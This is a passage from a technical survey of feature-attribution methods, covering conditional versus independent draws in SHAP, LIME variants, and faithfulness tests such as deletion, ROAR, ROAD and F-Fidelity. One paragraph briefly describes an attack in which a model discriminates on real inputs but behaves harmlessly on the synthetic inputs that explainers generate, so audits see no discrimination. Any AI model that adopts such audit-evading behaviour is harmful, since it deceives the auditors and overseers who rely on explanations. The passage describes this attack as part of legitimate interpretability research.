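With conditional draws, averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of $\tfrac12[(2.4-0)+(3-3)]=1.2$ for age and $\tfrac12[(3-0)+(3-2.4)]=1.8$ for credit history. With independent draws, the values are 0 for age and 3 for credit history.

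This resembles the bias from unrepresented features, except that credit history is part of the explanation here. Age gets a weight of 1.2 because the surrogate is a function of the mask. A zero for credit history stands for an average value of 0.8 when the mask keeps age and 0 when it doesn't, and a linear fit to the mask attributes part of that difference to age. If the explainer instead regresses the scores on the values actually drawn, the same realistic rows give a slope of 0 for age and 3 for credit history. Realistic inputs therefore don't necessarily give weight to a feature the model doesn't use. The regression on values recovers the correct slopes here because the model is linear. For a curved model, a straight-line fit to correlated features can again attribute part of one feature's effect to another.

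### The case for independent draws

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that an attribution answers a causal question about the model. They distinguish the true features of a person from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. Nobody can age thirty years without having time to build a longer credit history, but anyone can change the number in the age field and leave the other fields alone. The model's output depends only on the numbers in the fields. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" means setting a variable by intervention, this gives

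$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_R)\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is $F_{\text{ind}}$. One can compute it without knowing how age and credit history influence each other in the world, because the intervention happens inside the computer.

A simple counterexample to conditional draws has two binary features that are always equal and a model that returns the first one. At the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above its average, and conditional draws assign half of this difference to the second feature, which the model does not use.

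Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, raise the same objection using the Dummy axiom, which requires that a feature the model doesn't reference get zero attribution. Shapley values satisfy this axiom for the function $F$ of the mask, but $F_{\text{cond}}$ depends on age even though $f$ doesn't. In a test on data from 442 diabetes patients, they trained a linear model that used only three of ten measurements. Conditional draws also gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They warn that an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

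Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws but used independent draws as an approximation because they are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the independent draws correct and the conditional definition wrong, so they regard attempts to approximate that definition more closely as a step backwards.

Their experiments add little to this argument. In one, they picked four of 561 sensor measurements at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared both kinds of Shapley value with a reference attribution, repeating this 1,000 times. The reference was each feature's coefficient times its distance from its average. For a linear model, independent draws give exactly this value, apart from sampling error, so the other kind of Shapley value could not have matched it more closely.

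### The case for conditional draws

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue that Kernel SHAP's independence assumption "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. They extend Kernel SHAP to dependent features and report more accurate approximations to the true Shapley values. But they define the true values using conditional draws, so they would count the 0 and 3 in the credit example as errors. Each side of the dispute measures accuracy against its own definition of the true values.

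The better argument concerns what a model does with inputs unlike its training data. Suppose the credit model still returns $3b$ for almost everyone, but returns 30 when age exceeds credit history by more than 2. This applies to about one real applicant in 1,300, so the developer may have had too little data to notice. For the applicant with $a=b=1$, the Shapley values become:

| Draws | Age | Credit history |
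|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Conditional | 1.2 | 1.8 |

When the mask keeps age, about 16 per cent of the independent draws fall in the region where the model returns 30. The explanation now mostly describes behaviour that the lender will hardly ever encounter, while the conditional values barely change.

Independent draws correctly show that the model's output depends on age in that region. Someone debugging the model would want to find this exception, but an applicant far from the region would learn more from an explanation that leaves it out.

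A developer can also put such an exception into a model on purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real inputs but behaves harmlessly on the unrealistic ones that LIME and Kernel SHAP generate, so their explanations show no discrimination. Realistic queries would remove the difference that this attack relies on.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) trains a generative model to fill in the removed features with values that fit the kept ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the result at one point as an independent-draw value restricted to realistic completions. But if completions must fit the kept values, their distribution depends on those values, so this is a form of conditional drawing.

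### A question about the model or about the data

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, propose using independent draws for questions about the model and conditional draws for questions about relationships in the data. In the credit example, an auditor who wants to know whether the software uses the age field should get 0. A regulator who wants to know whether scores reveal age may find the 1.2 informative, because credit history is a proxy for age.

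This resolves much of the disagreement, but conditional attributions are only indirectly about the data. Conditional draws reflect how the features occur together, while the output being explained still comes from the model. Suppose that actual repayment, on the same scale, depends only on age and equals $3a$. A conditional explanation of repayment itself would give 1.8 to age and 1.2 to credit history, whereas the conditional explanation of the model gives 1.2 to age and 1.8 to credit history. Anyone who read the model's explanation as a finding about repayment would rank the two features in the wrong order.

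The distinction also doesn't cover someone who asks how the model treats inputs it will actually receive. This is a question about the model, but independent draws give a poor answer when there is an exception like the one above. Regressing on the drawn values helps, as does Apley's method of moving one feature a short distance in real rows.

Both remedies fail when two features are perfectly correlated. If age and credit history were, the models $3a$ and $3b$ would return the same score for every realistic applicant. Conditional draws would assign 1.5 to each feature for either model, and a regression on values couldn't separate the two features' effects. Only unrealistic inputs can show which feature the model uses. The distinction may not matter to a lender until it gets applicants whose credit history doesn't match their age.

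A coarser explanation may be enough for such features. Aas and colleagues propose explaining a prediction by groups of dependent variables. If we treat age and credit history as one unit, it gets an attribution of 3 under both kinds of draw. More generally, the choice of draw makes no difference if the units are independent of each other, but the explanation no longer shows which feature within a unit matters.

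### Where common methods stand

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it explains (such as a prediction or the model's loss), and how it summarizes each feature's influence (such as by a Shapley value or a coefficient in a linear surrogate). Because the choices are separate, one could combine LIME's linear surrogate with conditional draws, or Shapley values with grey patches. The table shows how some of these methods remove features. The last column, which is not part of the framework, shows whether the resulting inputs are realistic.

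| How the method removes features | Example | Does the replacement depend on the kept features? |
|---|---|---|
| Sets them to zero | Occlusion, which slides a blank patch over an image | No |
| Fills in default values | LIME for images | No |
| Blurs them | Meaningful Perturbations, for images | Only near the edges of the blurred area |
| Draws each one separately | Quantitative Input Influence | No |
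| Draws from a replacement distribution | LIME for tables | No |
| Draws them together, ignoring the kept features | Kernel SHAP | No |
| Draws them conditionally | SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it | Yes |
| Fills them in with a generative model | FIDO-CA, for images | Yes |
| Trains a separate model without them | An early Shapley method, IME | There is no replacement |

Covert and colleagues formalize removal with two requirements. The output for a mask must depend only on the kept values, and it must equal $f(x)$ when the mask keeps everything. Some common inverse mappings don't meet both. Filling an image region with its own mean colour violates the first, because the removed pixels still affect the output. LIME's default for tabular data can violate the second, because it redraws even the kept features within their bins. Its average output when the mask keeps everything may therefore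 differ from the prediction being explained.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *Explaining by Removing* that conditional draws are the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In the credit example, suppose $F(z)$ is the best forecast of the score from the kept features alone. Consistency then requires the forecast from age alone to equal the average of the forecasts from age and credit history, taken over the credit histories of people of that age. That average is 2.4, whereas independent draws give 0.

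The argument is sound if $F$ is a forecast from partial information. But Janzing and colleagues use $F$ to mean the effect of setting inputs, and an effect needn't obey the rules for forecasts, so the axioms can't settle the dispute.

### Estimating the conditional distribution

Independent draws require only a table of data, while conditional draws also require an estimate of how the features depend on each other, and errors in that estimate cause errors in the attributions. In the credit example, age's attribution is 1.5 times the correlation, so estimating the correlation at 0.5 instead of 0.8 would lower the attribution from 1.2 to 0.75.

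Sundararajan and Najmi used the training rows themselves as the distribution, without fitting a statistical model. They averaged the predictive model's output over the patients who matched the patient being explained on the kept measurements. If no other patient has exactly the same value on any measurement, keeping just one measurement leaves only the patient being explained. The first measurement added then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every measurement the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data gave all ten measurements equal attributions, including the seven that the model didn't use.

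Sundararajan and Najmi tried smoothing, which counts patients as matching on a measurement if they differ by less than 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. The two settings gave different attributions, and they found no clear way to choose between them. A rough calculation suggests that smoothing also leaves few matching patients. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, a patient who is average on all of them matches about 26 of the roughly 330 training patients on any one measurement at the 0.1 setting, about two on both of two given measurements, and usually none on all of three. Of the 1,024 masks for ten measurements, 968 keep three or more. Correlated measurements would leave more matches, but most masks would still have very few.

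Janzing and colleagues describe estimators by Aas and colleagues that avoid exact matching. One assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, whose conditional distributions have a simple formula. This works for the credit example, but it captures only linear relationships. If $b=a^2$ and $a$ is symmetric around zero, their correlation is zero, so the estimator would treat them as independent and generate impossible pairs.

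The other estimator weights each data row by how close its kept features are to the instance's. At the default setting, a row that is one standard deviation away on a single kept feature gets a weight of about 0.007. In the credit example, including rows with nearby ages lowers the average for "age only" from 2.4 to about 2.2 and the attribution for age from 1.2 to about 1.1, even with unlimited data. A narrower kernel would reduce the error but leave fewer rows to average over. Janzing and colleagues note that such estimates can be good with few features but are hard to get right with many.

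### Does realism make explanations more stable?

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2023) compared random and realistic neighbourhoods, but also changed how the surrogate is fitted. Its method, LINEX, draws two random resamples from one neighbourhood and fits a linear surrogate to each under constraints that make the two compete. The paper proves that, with independent features and suitable constraints, a feature gets zero if its ordinary coefficients in the two resamples have opposite signs, and the smaller coefficient if the signs agree. For example, coefficients of 2 and 3 become 2, while −1 and 3 become 0. The theorem can apply to neighbourhoods made with random noise, but not to most realistic ones, because their features aren't independent.

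The most complete results come from the iris flower data. Random neighbours were made by adding noise to the instance. Realistic neighbours came from MeLIME's generator or from MAPLE, a method that selects similar training rows. The numbers are averages over five kernel widths. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Surrogate and neighbourhood | Error at the instance | Change in coefficients between similar flowers | Consistency of signs |
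|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, random | 0.015 | 0.319 | 0.646 |
| LINEX, random | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.802 |
| MeLIME, generated | 0.008 | 0.219 | 0.629 |
| LINEX, generated | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.744 |
| MAPLE, selected rows | 0.009 | 0.261 | 0.458 |
| LINEX, selected rows | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.694 |

Stability depended more on the fitting rule than on the neighbours. Moving from LIME to MeLIME reduced the change in coefficients from 0.319 to 0.219, but the standard errors were 0.132 and 0.108, so the difference could be due to chance. Keeping the random neighbours and switching to LINEX reduced the change to 0.044. Part of this reduction is automatic, because LINEX produces small coefficients, which can't differ by much. But the signs also became more consistent, which shrinking alone wouldn't achieve. On medical expenditure data, selecting real rows as neighbours made the coefficients change slightly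 more than LIME's (0.007 against 0.005).

Realistic neighbours had a clearer advantage in error. Without LINEX, they reduced the surrogate's error relative to the model's output at the instance in all five datasets, for example from 0.158 to 0.063 for medical expenditure and from 0.191 to 0.100 for small photographs. This means fidelity improved, but that is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

Unrealistic inputs can destabilize an explanation. In one case, grey patches drove an image classifier's probabilities close to zero, which left LIME with nothing to fit. But the LINEX results give little reason to expect that using realistic inputs will be enough to make coefficients stable.

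### What to report with an attribution

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends independent draws as the default for tree models on tables, with a discussion of conditional draws when the correlation is structural, for instance when one column is calculated from another. It also proposes a checklist of ten things to report with any explanation of this kind:

1. The model, how it was trained, and the exact output being explained, such as a probability or a raw score.
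2. What counts as a feature, how features are grouped, and any processing of the attributions before display.
3. The baseline or reference data that supplies the replacements.
4. What removal means, such as independent draws, conditional draws or one fixed replacement.
5. How the method samples masks, or which path it follows between the baseline and the instance.
6. Which axioms the method satisfies with these settings.
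7. The number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty.
8. Whether the explanation changes when someone randomizes the model's weights or the training labels.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
10. Which known failures could affect this case.

The third and fourth items cover most of the disagreement between the two camps. A lender that reports 0 for age should state that it filled the removed columns with values from random applicants, and should mention under the tenth item that age and credit history are correlated.

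Conditional draws need a fuller description than the fourth checklist item requires, because a Gaussian estimate and a kernel estimate can give different attributions even though both are called conditional. The checklist also has no explicit place to record whether the surrogate was fitted to the masks or to the drawn values. In the credit example, that choice alone determines whether age receives any attribution when the sampled applicants are realistic.

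## How can one test whether an explanation is faithful?

The ninth item on that checklist is a measure of faithfulness, but the measures in use detect different faults. Some detect a surrogate that fits its samples badly, and others detect an inverse mapping that builds the wrong inputs. Very few reveal that a user is drawing conclusions the attributions can't support. It makes sense to check the fit first, because that takes the least effort, and then to test the inputs that the inverse mapping builds.

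### The fit on fresh samples

The explainer draws new masks, rebuilds inputs with the same inverse mapping $h$, and compares the outputs of the black-box model $f$ on those inputs with the surrogate's predictions. This comparison detects overfitting. In the ContextCite example, with 98 coefficients and only 32 masks, least squares can match all 32 outputs exactly and still predict new ones badly.

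Checking the surrogate on fresh samples doesn't test $h$, because the same $h$ generates them. The surrogate that attributed the effect of politeness to length would fit new letters as well as it fitted the old ones.

If $h$ is random, a low score may only reflect its randomness. To find out, the explainer can build two inputs from each fresh mask. Call their outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$. Their random parts are independent, so for a given mask

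$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y_1-g)(y_2-g)\bigr]=(F-g)^2$$

where $g$ is the surrogate's prediction and $F$ the model's average output for the mask. The average of these products measures the surrogate's misfit without the noise. In the earlier example where $h$ replaced $x_1$ with 3 or 6 at random, the outputs were 6 or 12 and the surrogate predicted 9. The product is then 9 or −9 equally often, which averages to zero. The low $R^2$ in that example therefore came entirely from the randomness in $h$.

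### Comparing the rebuilt input with the request

One can check $h$ directly by applying the forward map to each rebuilt input and comparing the resulting description with the mask. Suppose a word raises the output by 0.4, but an infiller puts the word back in half the texts from which the mask removed it. The average output for masks that remove the word is then 0.2 too high, so the word's coefficient drops from 0.4 to 0.2. Recomputing the descriptions shows which removals failed. If the failures are random and the word's effect adds to those of the other words, fitting the surrogate to the recomputed descriptions brings the coefficient back to 0.4.

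*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) builds this step into an explainer for images. It replaces LIME's patches with whole new images from one of two samplers. The first uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers and back without loss. The sampler moves the photograph's list part of the way towards a randomly drawn list and converts the result into an image. The second uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the photograph reversibly and then removes it with a little randomness, producing a slightly different photograph.

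Both samplers change every region to some degree, so a mask of ones and zeros can't describe the result. POMELO instead measures how much of each region survived:

$$r_i=1-\frac{D(x_i,\tilde x_i)}{\max_v D(x_i,v)}$$

Here $x_i$ and $\tilde x_i$ are the pixels of region $i$ in the original and generated images, and $D$ is the sum of absolute differences between pixels. The denominator is the largest difference that any content could produce. For a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible change is 0.8, so a generated brightness of 0.6 gives $r=1-0.2/0.8=0.75$. The surrogate takes the measured values of $r$ as its inputs.

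The same formula can check LIME's ordinary masked images. Filling a uniform sky with its own mean colour, for example, gives $r=1$ where the mask value is 0. Pixel distance is a crude measure of visible change, because shifting a striped pattern sideways changes nearly every pixel but hardly changes what a person sees.

Recomputing the description also can't correct for features that always change together. Ademi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. Their sampler would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both even if the classifier used only hair. The same problem arises when age and credit history are perfectly correlated. Ademi and colleagues consider highlighting both features useful for finding spurious correlations, and they say that POMELO explains the model and the data distribution together.

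### Measuring what else changed

One should also measure properties that the description omits, such as a text's length and tone or an image's brightness, and regress each of them on the masks. The formula for omitted-variable bias then gives an estimate of how much each omission distorts the attributions. Suppose texts that keep the word "refund" are on average 0.2 units less polite than texts without it, and the model's score rises by 3 per unit of politeness. "Refund" then gets a spurious attribution of about −0.6. Adding measured politeness to the surrogate should raise the word's coefficient by about 0.6. This check only works for properties that someone thought to measure.

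The model's predictions can reveal further changes. Ademi and colleagues explained a network that sorts small portraits by hair colour and counted its predictions for each kind of altered portrait. Black patches pushed the predictions towards "black hair". In a portrait of a blond person, the attribution of any region therefore combines the effect of removing that region with the effect of adding black. A user could easily mistake this missingness bias for evidence about hair.

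They also used a network's internal features to score how far each kind of image lay from the training portraits. A higher score means a less typical image.

| Images | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 398 |
| Real portraits | 413 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| Inpainted regions | 418 |
| Regions in their mean colour | 423 |
| Blurred regions | 496 |
| Grey regions | 611 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles | 640 |
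| Black regions | 717 |

By this measure, a photograph of a truck is more like a portrait than a portrait with black patches is. The low score for mean colour is not a reason to use it, however, because replacing with mean colour often removes very little.

### Models with known answers

If we know how the black-box model behaves, we can compare an explanation with that behaviour. The crudest version of this test replaces the model's weights with random ones and checks that the explanation changes. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (Tan, 2023) points out that passing doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because most outputs that depend on the model pass, including many that explain nothing. Local surrogates should pass almost automatically, since they are fitted to the model's outputs.

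Comparing exact numbers is harder, because the right attribution depends on the replacement. For $x_1x_2$ at $(4,2)$, both 4 and −4 were correct coefficients. A safer test uses features that the model ignores, which should get zero attribution under any replacement if the question is what the model responds to.

Query access to a model is enough to build a version that provably ignores a feature, by overwriting that feature before each query. For instance, a few lines of code can set every applicant's age to 40 before passing the row to the credit model, so the combined model can't respond to age. The explainer then runs on the combined model with the same $h$, masks and weights as before, and any attribution to age beyond sampling noise is spurious. This test would catch the conditional draws that gave age an attribution of 1.2 in the credit example. With a wrapper that deletes "brilliant"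 from every text, it would also catch the language model that wrote gloomy sentences whenever the mask removed "brilliant". A pass applies only to the tested feature and inverse mapping.

In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind GLIME, rely on training to make a feature irrelevant. They look for a fault they call "explanatory inversion", in which an explanation justifies the output after the fact instead of describing how the input led to it. The term is unrelated to feature inversion, the step from a mask back to an input.

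They train a model on data in which some feature carries no information. Only at test time do they tie that feature to the output, by setting it to

$$\tilde x=\psi M(x)+\varepsilon$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output, $\psi$ is 0.8 in the main experiments and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A faithful explanation should still ignore the feature. The tabular data had two informative columns and four irrelevant ones. In the image task, the model told circles from squares, and the test images of squares got a bright pixel in the top-left corner. In the text task, the label depended on the words "apple" and "banana", and the word "peach" went into 95 per cent of the positive test sentences.

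Their inversion score combines two quantities, $R$ and $F$, as $\sqrt{(R^2+(1-F)^2)/2}$. $R$ is the correlation between changes in the attributions and changes in the output. $F$ is the average effect of perturbing a feature, weighted by the features' attributions. For the tabular data they also report alignment, the cosine similarity between the attributions and the known importance of the columns. These are the results for LIME, in per cent:

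| Model | Alignment before | Alignment after | Inversion score before | Inversion score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 85.9 | 81.4 | 21.8 | 39.9 |
| Support vector machine | 87.9 | 82.6 | 24.0 | 40.5 |
| Small neural network | 89.1 | 85.2 | 26.8 | 43.6 |
| Image network | – | – | 53.8 | 62.1 |
| Text network | – | – | 58.0 | 58.5 |

The clearest finding is a modest loss of alignment. For the random forest, the angle between LIME's attributions and the known importance grew from about 31 to 36 degrees.

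The inversion score is harder to trust. Suppose a model responds to a single feature, whose removal changes the output by 0.2, and an explanation credits only that feature. The explanation is exactly right, but $F$ is only 0.2, so the inversion score is 57 per cent even if $R$ is zero. The high scores for the text network could therefore come from small changes in its output. It is also unclear why a high $R$ should count against an explanation, since attributions ought to change when a feature's effect on the output changes. According to the paper's definition, a higher $R$ means less inversion, but in the formula a higher $R$ raises the inversion score.

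Another doubt about the design is that LIME explains one instance at a time, so when it deletes "peach" it uses no information about the word accompanying positive sentences elsewhere in the test set. If the model ignores the word, its coefficient tends to zero whatever the correlation, provided that the surrogate includes all the words. The nearly constant score for text is consistent with this. Where an attribution to the injected feature does grow, the model may be using it, because training on an uninformative column doesn't force a network to give it a weight of exactly zero. Changing only the injected feature and watching the output would show whether the model uses it for each instance.

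### Deletion tests favour explainers with the same replacement

Most published comparisons of explainers use a deletion test. It removes the units of an input in order of attribution, starting with the highest, and records the model's output after each step. An explanation scores better if the output falls faster. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the units in the same order.

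A deletion test must replace each unit it removes with something, so it needs an inverse mapping of its own. For example, the model $f=x_1+x_2$ outputs 6 at $(4,2)$. An explainer that replaces removed features with values from $(0,0)$ gives attributions of 4 and 2, while one that uses $(3,0)$ gives 1 and 2. Both results are correct for the replacement used, but the first implies that a deletion test should remove $x_1$ first, and the second implies $x_2$.

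| Replacement in the test | Output without $x_1$ (first explainer's choice) | Output without $x_2$ (second explainer's choice) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | 5 | 4 |

Each explainer wins the test that uses its own replacement.

Ademi and colleagues found the same pattern in their portraits. They ran deletion and insertion tests, which they call descriptive accuracy, with five replacements: black, grey, the region's mean colour, blur and inpainting. Perturbation methods scored best when the test used the matching replacement. They hesitate to draw firm conclusions from such scores and ask for new metrics. They use inpainting for their summary of fidelity, arguing that it is the most suitable replacement because it captures interactions between features. Given their finding, however, this choice would favour explainers that perturb images in a similar way.

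A fairer comparison would use several replacements that none of the competing explainers use, and include a random ranking as a control. If an explainer beats the random ranking by a wide margin under every replacement, that is evidence that its top units matter. A small margin is harder to interpret, as in the tests that blacked out squares for the ResNet.

### ROAR, ROAD and F-Fidelity

Deletion also produces off-distribution inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. When they trained a new network on images damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the first classifier's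 accuracy fell mainly because the inputs were unlike its training images.

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from every training and test image, trains networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. In a check on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, the features were removed in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, wrongly suggesting that the order was good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone. On photographs, the basic gradient methods tested did no better than a random ranking.

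The main objection to ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the explanations. Suppose two columns are identical and the original model uses only the first. A correct explanation ranks the first column highest, but after that column is removed, the new network learns to use the second and accuracy doesn't change, so the correct explanation looks worthless. ROAR thus measures how well a network can predict the label from the remaining pixels, which depends partly on the data.

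The pattern of removed pixels can reveal the label. If a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right, a good explanation marks pixels on the object's side as important. Once those pixels are removed, the retrained network can predict the label from the position of the hole. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on only the masks, which show where pixels were removed, for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

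Their method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), hides the shape of the removed region. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adds a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the averaging equations for all of them together.

To test the repair, Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels and 0.61 when neighbour averages did. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed well, with correlations of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. ROAD therefore skips the retraining, so it scores the original network and takes less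 than 1 per cent of the time needed with retraining. But the two removal orders can produce similar rankings that are still wrong, and averages of neighbouring pixels, like mean colour, can restore a smooth region almost perfectly.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) object to both ROAR and ROAD in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They smoothed attribution maps with filters that don't use the model, so the smoothed maps can't contain more information about it than the originals. A Gaussian blur still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81.

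This alone doesn't make the tests invalid, because smoothing can remove noise from a map and so rank the pixels better without adding information. In a more damaging second experiment, Song and colleagues ran ROAR on photographs of birds with two random rankings, one that removed scattered pixels and one that removed a single rectangle. With half the image removed, the retrained networks reached an accuracy of 71 per cent for scattered pixels and 28 per cent for the rectangle. By ROAR's standard the rectangle is a far better explanation, even though neither ranking used the model. LIME scores whole regions, so ROAR could favour it over methods that score single pixels because of the shape of its masks. A random ranking of the same regions would be a better control than random pixels.

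*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids leaking the label by fine-tuning one copy of the model without reference to any explanation, on inputs with randomly removed parts, up to a fixed share $\beta$ of the input. The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked units, capped at the same share because the copy was not trained on larger removals. With 100 regions, $\beta=0.1$ and an explanation that marks 40 regions as important, a test meant to remove half of the 40 would remove only ten.

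They checked the tests themselves by adding increasing amounts of random noise to one explainer's maps and seeing whether each test recovered the known order from cleanest to noisiest. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the test recovered this order when removing the top-ranked pixels, and −1 means that it reversed the order. SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM both produce attribution maps from a network's internals.

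| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Partial random deletion, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the noisier maps higher in both Grad-CAM columns. Much of F-Fidelity's advantage comes from removing only some of the top-ranked pixels, and fine-tuning made a visible difference in only one column. When the tests kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the others, all four ranked the maps in the correct order. On film reviews with a simpler network, plain deletion did as well as F-Fidelity.

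F-Fidelity still scores a fine-tuned copy of the model, which may rely on different features from the original. The check with added noise compares versions of a single explainer, so it doesn't show that the test compares explainers fairly when their masks have different shapes.

As with the retrained classifiers in earlier sections, a developer can remove the mismatch by deploying the fine-tuned model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this for text. Masked language models are usually trained with only 12 to 15 per cent of tokens masked, whereas a deletion test masks anything from none to all of them. The paper fine-tunes the classifier to handle any number of masked tokens, then uses a statistical test to check that the masked texts are in-distribution.

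### Agreement with people

Many evaluations compare the units an explanation highlights with those that people marked as relevant. This measures plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. It would measure faithfulness only if the model relied on the same evidence as people, and the explanation is meant to show whether it does.

Ademi and colleagues compared explanations from POMELO and LIME with masks of facial features drawn by annotators, and POMELO's matched the masks better. They state that such overlap doesn't show how well an explanation captures the model's decision process. If the hair-colour classifier relied on a copyright tag in the corner, a faithful explanation would highlight the tag and score close to zero. LIME-LLM's scores against human rationales have the same weakness. A poor match is still worth investigating, because either the explanation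 or the model must be doing something people didn't expect.

### The impossibility theorem

Even an explanation that passes these tests may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider questions about what happens near the instance when one feature changes, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. They prove a limit for attribution methods with two properties:

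- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the instance and the average output over the baseline, the data that supplies the replacements.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires that the baseline sometimes place the feature outside the range the question is about, and that the family of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

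Now suppose a user wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour near the instance, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the probability of recognizing the first kind and sensitivity the probability of recognizing the second, each for the least favourable model of that kind. Then, for any rule the user might adopt,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

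A coin flip, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the instance be $x=0$, and let the baseline be 0 or 3 with equal probability. Completeness fixes the attribution at $f(0)-\tfrac12[f(0)+f(3)]$, which is 1 if $f(0)=0$ and $f(3)=-2$. With those two values fixed, the attribution is 1 whether the model rises, falls or stays flat between −1 and 1.

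Under the theorem, an attribution of 1 still correctly compares the instance with the baseline, but it is a mistake to infer from it what a small change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

The guarantee concerns the worst-case model, so it doesn't establish how often the inference fails in practice. Experiments on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets tested whether each method could be used to infer if raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but no method did so on images.

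The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME isn't complete. The version in these experiments also sampled from narrow Gaussian noise around the instance, as GLIME-Gauss does, which suits questions about small changes. Default LIME has a similar limit for a simpler reason, which is that it gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on every input $h$ builds.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To learn whether the output responds to a feature, the user varies that feature at random within the range of interest and watches for a change. This works if there is a known limit $L$ on how steeply the output can change, because a model can't then hide a large response in a tiny interval. They prove that $n$ queries never raise a false alarm, and that they detect a change of size $\varepsilon$ within a range of width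 $\delta$ with probability

$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

With $L=1$, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five queries give a detection rate of 92 per cent. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries. Direct queries also require a way to change only the feature being tested, so testing a smile or a tone of voice still requires an inverse mapping.

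### A test sequence for one explanation

The following steps suit someone who can query the model but not retrain it. If step 3, 4 or 5 fails, the later steps are not worth running until the inverse mapping is fixed.

1. **Write down the question.** It could be about a small change, about replacing a unit with something specific, or about differences between realistic inputs. This follows the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues.
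2. **Test the surrogate on fresh masks.** ContextCite's evaluation did this. Building two inputs per mask to separate misfit from noise is an addition, which follows from the derivation above.
3. **Recompute the description of each rebuilt input and compare it with the mask.** Ademi and colleagues fit their surrogate to recomputed descriptions. Using the comparison to detect failed removals is an inference from their design.
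4. **Measure what else changed.** Regress length, tone, brightness or other suspects on the masks, then add them to the surrogate and see which coefficients move. The bias formula is standard statistics, and its use as a routine check is reasoned from it.
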